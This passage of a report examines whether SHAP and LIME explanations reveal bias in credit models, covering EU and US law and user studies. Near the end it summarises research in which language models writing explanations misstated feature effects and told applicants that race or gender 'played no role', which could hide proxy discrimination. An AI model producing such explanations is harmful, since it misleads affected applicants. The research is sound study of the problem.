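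The tested models were small, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. LIME drew only 300 artificial applicants rather than the usual 5,000, which makes the random variation between runs about four times as large. A version of LIME that explains the nearest case with the opposite decision averaged 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 minutes for ordinary LIME.

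The proof guarantees that the bank followed the promised procedure, but the result may still be uninformative. In the interaction model, for example, LIME's default settings give group membership a coefficient of −0.14 for an applicant from group 1 with a long credit record. That coefficient has the wrong sign, but a correct proof would still certify that the bank computed it as promised.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the owner could have trained the committed model to give innocuous explanations. Ruling this out would require a separate proof of how the owner trained it. ExpProof covers LIME but not SHAP, and it doesn't measure group outcomes. Other researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to verify fairness properties of confidential models, which may be closer to what an auditor wants to know.

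### European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court explained what this requires in a case about an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

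The ruling requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this requirement. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

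A SHAP list meets only part of this duty. It names the data and gives each item a number, but most applicants would not understand how the company calculated them. It also doesn't show which changes would have altered the decision. In the direct model, a refused applicant from group 0 gets −0.1 for group membership and −0.1 for not owning a home. The bank could follow the court's suggestion more closely by rerunning the model and telling the applicant that owning a home would have led to approval.

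Companies can't avoid the duty just by calling the information a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. A judge may therefore see more than the applicant.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers decisions based solely on automated processing. However, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites a 2023 ruling that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

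The EU's AI Act also entitles people significantly affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right covers most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education and access to essential services, but it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it does not apply where the GDPR's right does. The AI Act's right could therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the decision and uses the score as only one consideration.

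Article 86 has probably not taken practical effect yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. The regulation doesn't amend Article 86, but the article depends on that classification. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit model could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

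A SHAP list could help identify the main elements of a decision, but it doesn't describe the system's role in it. To understand that role, an applicant would need to know whether the loan officer ever overrules the score. BEUC also wants explanations to be good enough for people to recognize violations of their rights. One person's SHAP list can't show them a violation that involves proxy reliance, because it doesn't compare groups.

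Other parts of the amended act may be more useful to auditors. National bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation from the authorities that supervise AI systems, and those authorities must obtain it from the owner if necessary. The amendments also let owners of all kinds of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the amendments don't require anyone to do so.

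### American rules on reasons and disparate impact

*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes in the CFPB's April 2026 rule, none of which concerns lenders' duty to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant.

SHAP suits this duty better than the European ones, because a lender can give the features with the most negative attributions as a short list of reasons. The lender must still choose a defensible comparison group, because the choice can change the leading reason. In the direct model, group membership and home ownership are equally important reasons for the refusal. If group stood for race, an accurate notice would reveal unlawful discrimination. The lender would then have the strongest motive to give a misleading reason, and the applicant could not check it without access to the model.

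The April rule removed disparate impact liability, effective July 21, 2026. It replaced language from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, which links the change to an April 2025 executive order. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

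The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued over the rule in May (*NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). The plaintiffs include a provider of services for detecting and reducing bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027.

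If the rule survives, a gap between groups will not be enough for a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and auditors will need evidence of why the lender chose a feature. A list of SHAP values can't provide that evidence. In the proxy model, a non-owner's SHAP value for home ownership is −0.2 whether the bank chose the feature to predict repayment or to exclude group 0. An auditor would need design documents, internal messages and records of the alternatives the bank considered to tell which was the reason. Getting them would usually take a court or regulator.

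## Showing explanations to the people who decide

Even when an explanation is accurate, a loan officer, judge or applicant still has to interpret it. User studies measure whether readers feel that a model is fair, whether they notice when it isn't, and whether they make fairer decisions with its help. People often confuse these outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while worsening another.

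### Feeling that a model is fair

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same model recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME highlights on job-related words such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns. The highlights came from two models that used different words but agreed on all 14 biographies.

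People rated the model's fairness at 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when explanations showed it using job-related words, and at 2.54 when they showed it using gendered ones. The recommendations contained the same six errors in both cases, so the ratings depended on the words the model used rather than on whom its errors harmed. All six errors matched a stereotype, with the model classifying three women professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

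People's own views also affect their ratings. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 online workers predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, from a model fitted to the COMPAS data with race as an input. Each person judged the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7 and saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each feature in the model
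- reoffending rates in the training data for each category, such as each age group
- the share of identical past cases with the predicted outcome, or the most similar case if there were none
- the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction, as in a flip test

In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. People rated these predictions as less fair, especially when a flip-test explanation stated the reversal outright. But the explanation's effect appeared only among people who already considered using race unfair. About a third of the participants considered race an acceptable or neutral factor, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than a version corrected for racial bias. The evidence for the explanation's effect is also somewhat weak, because it was not statistically significant until the researchers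 took these views into account.

The study deliberately included many cases where race was decisive, but such cases made up only about 2% of the test data. Most defendants who received a flip-test explanation of their own prediction would therefore have seen no mention of race, even though the model used it.

### Why a list without race or sex reassures people

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant from group 0 who doesn't own a home, and shows them a list of their SHAP values. In the direct model, the list contains −0.1 for group membership and −0.1 for home ownership. In the proxy model, it contains only −0.2 for home ownership. A reader looking for unfair treatment would probably object to the first list and accept the second, even though the gap in average score between the groups is nearly the same, at 0.36 in the direct model and 0.32 in the proxy model.

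The second list doesn't show that home ownership is far more common in group 1. A reader who looks for "race" or "sex" on the list is checking only for direct reliance, and may wrongly conclude from their absence that there is no proxy reliance either.

### Noticing a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of explanations in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 350 people who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added made-up details to real loan records and trained two models biased against women. One used the applicant's sex, and the other used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for sex because some applicants had attended women's colleges. Participants saw the model's predictions for ten applicants, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The model predicted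 repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

The researchers then told everyone about this difference. Some participants who saw universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how each step changed people's answers and decisions. The parity ratio is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant by the study's standard.

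| Step | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | People who disagreed with the model because it was unfair | Women approved | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a chart that includes sex | −0.89 | +33 points | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Add a chart that includes university | +0.11 (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Chart with sex, then disclose the bias | −0.01 (n.s.) | +7 points (n.s.) | +8 points | +0.09 (n.s.) |
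| Chart with university, then disclose the bias | −0.43 | +3 points (n.s.) | +7 points | +0.10 |
| Chart with university, then disclose the bias and the correlation | −0.66 | +22 points | +10 points | +0.16 |

A chart that included sex helped people recognize the bias, but a chart with only the proxy did not. Some participants instead accepted the weight the model gave to universities. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People who generally trusted AI more were less likely to notice the proxy.

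The share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 22 percentage points when they were told both that it was biased and which universities were associated with women. Telling them only that it was biased raised the share very little.

An explanation that is easy to interpret doesn't necessarily help people notice bias. In the small test of hate speech explanations by Wang and colleagues, six annotators found a gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, scoring it 3.2 out of 5, but their ratings of racial bias using it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the flip tests. They found attention weights, which show how much a language model attends to each word, the hardest to interpret (2.3), yet their bias ratings using these weights had a correlation of 0.40 with the flip tests. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 48 predictions.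 If the predictions were independent, the 95% intervals would be about −0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.6.

### Making fairer decisions

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, recognizing bias did not lead people to correct it. People who saw the chart that included sex were much more likely to call the model unfair, but they also approved 13 percentage points fewer women. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people rationalize unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Decisions also became more accurate by the study's measure, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often.

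Disclosing the bias and the correlation reversed the harm from the chart, but people shown both the chart and the disclosures made decisions no fairer than those shown neither. The two groups' parity ratios differed by at most 0.03 in either direction. The disclosures always came after the first ten applicants, so practice could also have contributed to the changes. But practice probably had little effect, because the parity ratio did not change significantly among people who got the disclosures without a chart.

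Explanations may also affect decisions after people stop seeing them. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang, Liang and Yin of bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

In the biography study, the gendered highlights did make decisions fairer. Without an explanation, people mistook 41% of women professors for teachers but only 22% of men professors. The gendered highlights narrowed this gap from 19 to 10 percentage points, while the job-related highlights widened it.

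But the explanations did not make people better at recognizing the model's mistakes. People's accuracy was 59.5% without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gallaga's University of Texas article, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest, but the additional overrides included both correct and incorrect ones.

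The gap shrank because all the model's mistakes in the study matched stereotypes, and people who saw gendered words tended to override the model's predictions in the opposite direction. If the model had misclassified male professors as teachers, the same reaction could have widened the gap.

### Data scientists can overtrust the tools too

Technical training doesn't prevent these problems. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and InterpretML's additive models, and surveyed 197. Several of the researchers had developed InterpretML. Jude (2020) reports in a summary of the paper that data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. A bank therefore can't assume that its technical staff will notice when a chart is misleading.

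Experience may make people more careful with these tools, but not necessarily better at detecting bias with them. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*. The novices used the tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

Global importance charts are particularly easy to misread. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls the ones in SHAP and InterpretML "makeshift" because they average the absolute values of explanations designed for single predictions. Suppose a bank scores applicants at 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2H, where R is the length of the credit record and H is home ownership. The bar for R is twice as long as the bar for H. But long credit records are equally common in both groups, so home ownership accounts for the entire approval gap between them, and a reader who investigated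 the longest bar first would start with the wrong feature.

### Explanations written by language models

Most applicants don't know what a SHAP value means, so some explanation systems use language models to turn the numbers into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested whether these texts are equally good for different groups. They fitted models to data on credit, employment, school performance and law school admission, leaving out sensitive features such as sex, age and race. From each dataset, they took 100 people with unfavorable predictions. They gave five language models each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and asked for an explanation of up to 250 words.

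The most faithful model, claude-sonnet-4-6, described the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for gpt-4o-mini. In 86% of these errors across the five models, the model gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision.

Women and young employees were more often affected by such errors in the employment data, a survey of workers in Saudi Arabia. Having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favor there, but gpt-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the reasoning that more experience goes with commitment. That much experience was more common among women and young employees, so the errors affected them more:

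| Employees | Share with one to five years of experience | Texts with the correct direction for the most important feature |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 37% |
| Men | 26% | 70% |
| Aged 21–30 | 69% | 34% |
| Aged 31 or over | 16% | 67% |

Changing only a young employee's stated age barely affected the accuracy of the text. The language model was reacting to the employee's years of experience, much as a predictive model can disadvantage a group through a proxy.

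Hiding the sensitive features from gpt-4o-mini also made its explanations less accurate. The share of feature values it stated correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21–30. Some explanations described employees who had job offers from other companies as having received few. The two most expensive language models, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1, had no significant group differences in faithfulness, so such errors may become less common as models improve.

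The texts rarely mentioned sensitive features. Outside the school data, 45 of the 46 mentions were statements that the predictive model had not used them. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 wrote to law school applicants that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". This was true in that neither was an input, but a reader could easily think it also ruled out reliance on proxies. The bank with the proxy model could tell every applicant it refused from group 0 the same thing.

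These statements also left less room for other features. Claude-sonnet-4-6's texts with such a statement mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for its other texts. The model included the statements for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%, so race itself caused the higher rate.

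In the school data, some texts attributed the prediction to a student's poor health, although the researchers had told the language models that the predictive model did not use health.

Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the written explanations separately from the predictive model and its SHAP values. An auditor should generate each text with the sensitive feature shown, with it hidden, and with it changed to another value, then compare the texts between groups and check them against the SHAP values.

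### What to show beside a SHAP or LIME chart

The study of loan decisions suggests that a chart should appear with information about groups. For the proxy model, an audit report could put the following beside the SHAP chart:

| Information | Entry for the proxy model |
|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | The bank approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 |
| Who has each important feature | 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 own homes |
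| Share of the gap | Home ownership accounts for all of the 0.32 gap in average score |
| Flip test | Changing group membership changes no decisions |
| Evidence for using the feature | Repayment rates for home owners and other applicants within each group |
| Settings | Software version, background data, SHAP version (interventional or conditional) and confidence intervals |

The report should also avoid saying only that group membership played no role. It would be more informative to say, "The model does not use group membership as an input. It uses home ownership, which is nine times as common in group 1 as in group 0." For a LIME chart, the report should include the kernel width in the settings and add the surrogate's R² and the surrogate's score for the applicant. If the chart shows average absolute attributions, the auditor should add each group's signed averages.

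This information is meant for people judging the model as a whole. A bank that wants to show explanations to loan officers deciding individual cases should first test whether the explanations help. It could randomly assign officers to see the model's scores with or without explanations, then compare approval gaps and error rates. Asking officers whether the explanations make the model seem fair would not show this, because people can rate a model as fairer when its explanations merely leave out gendered words.
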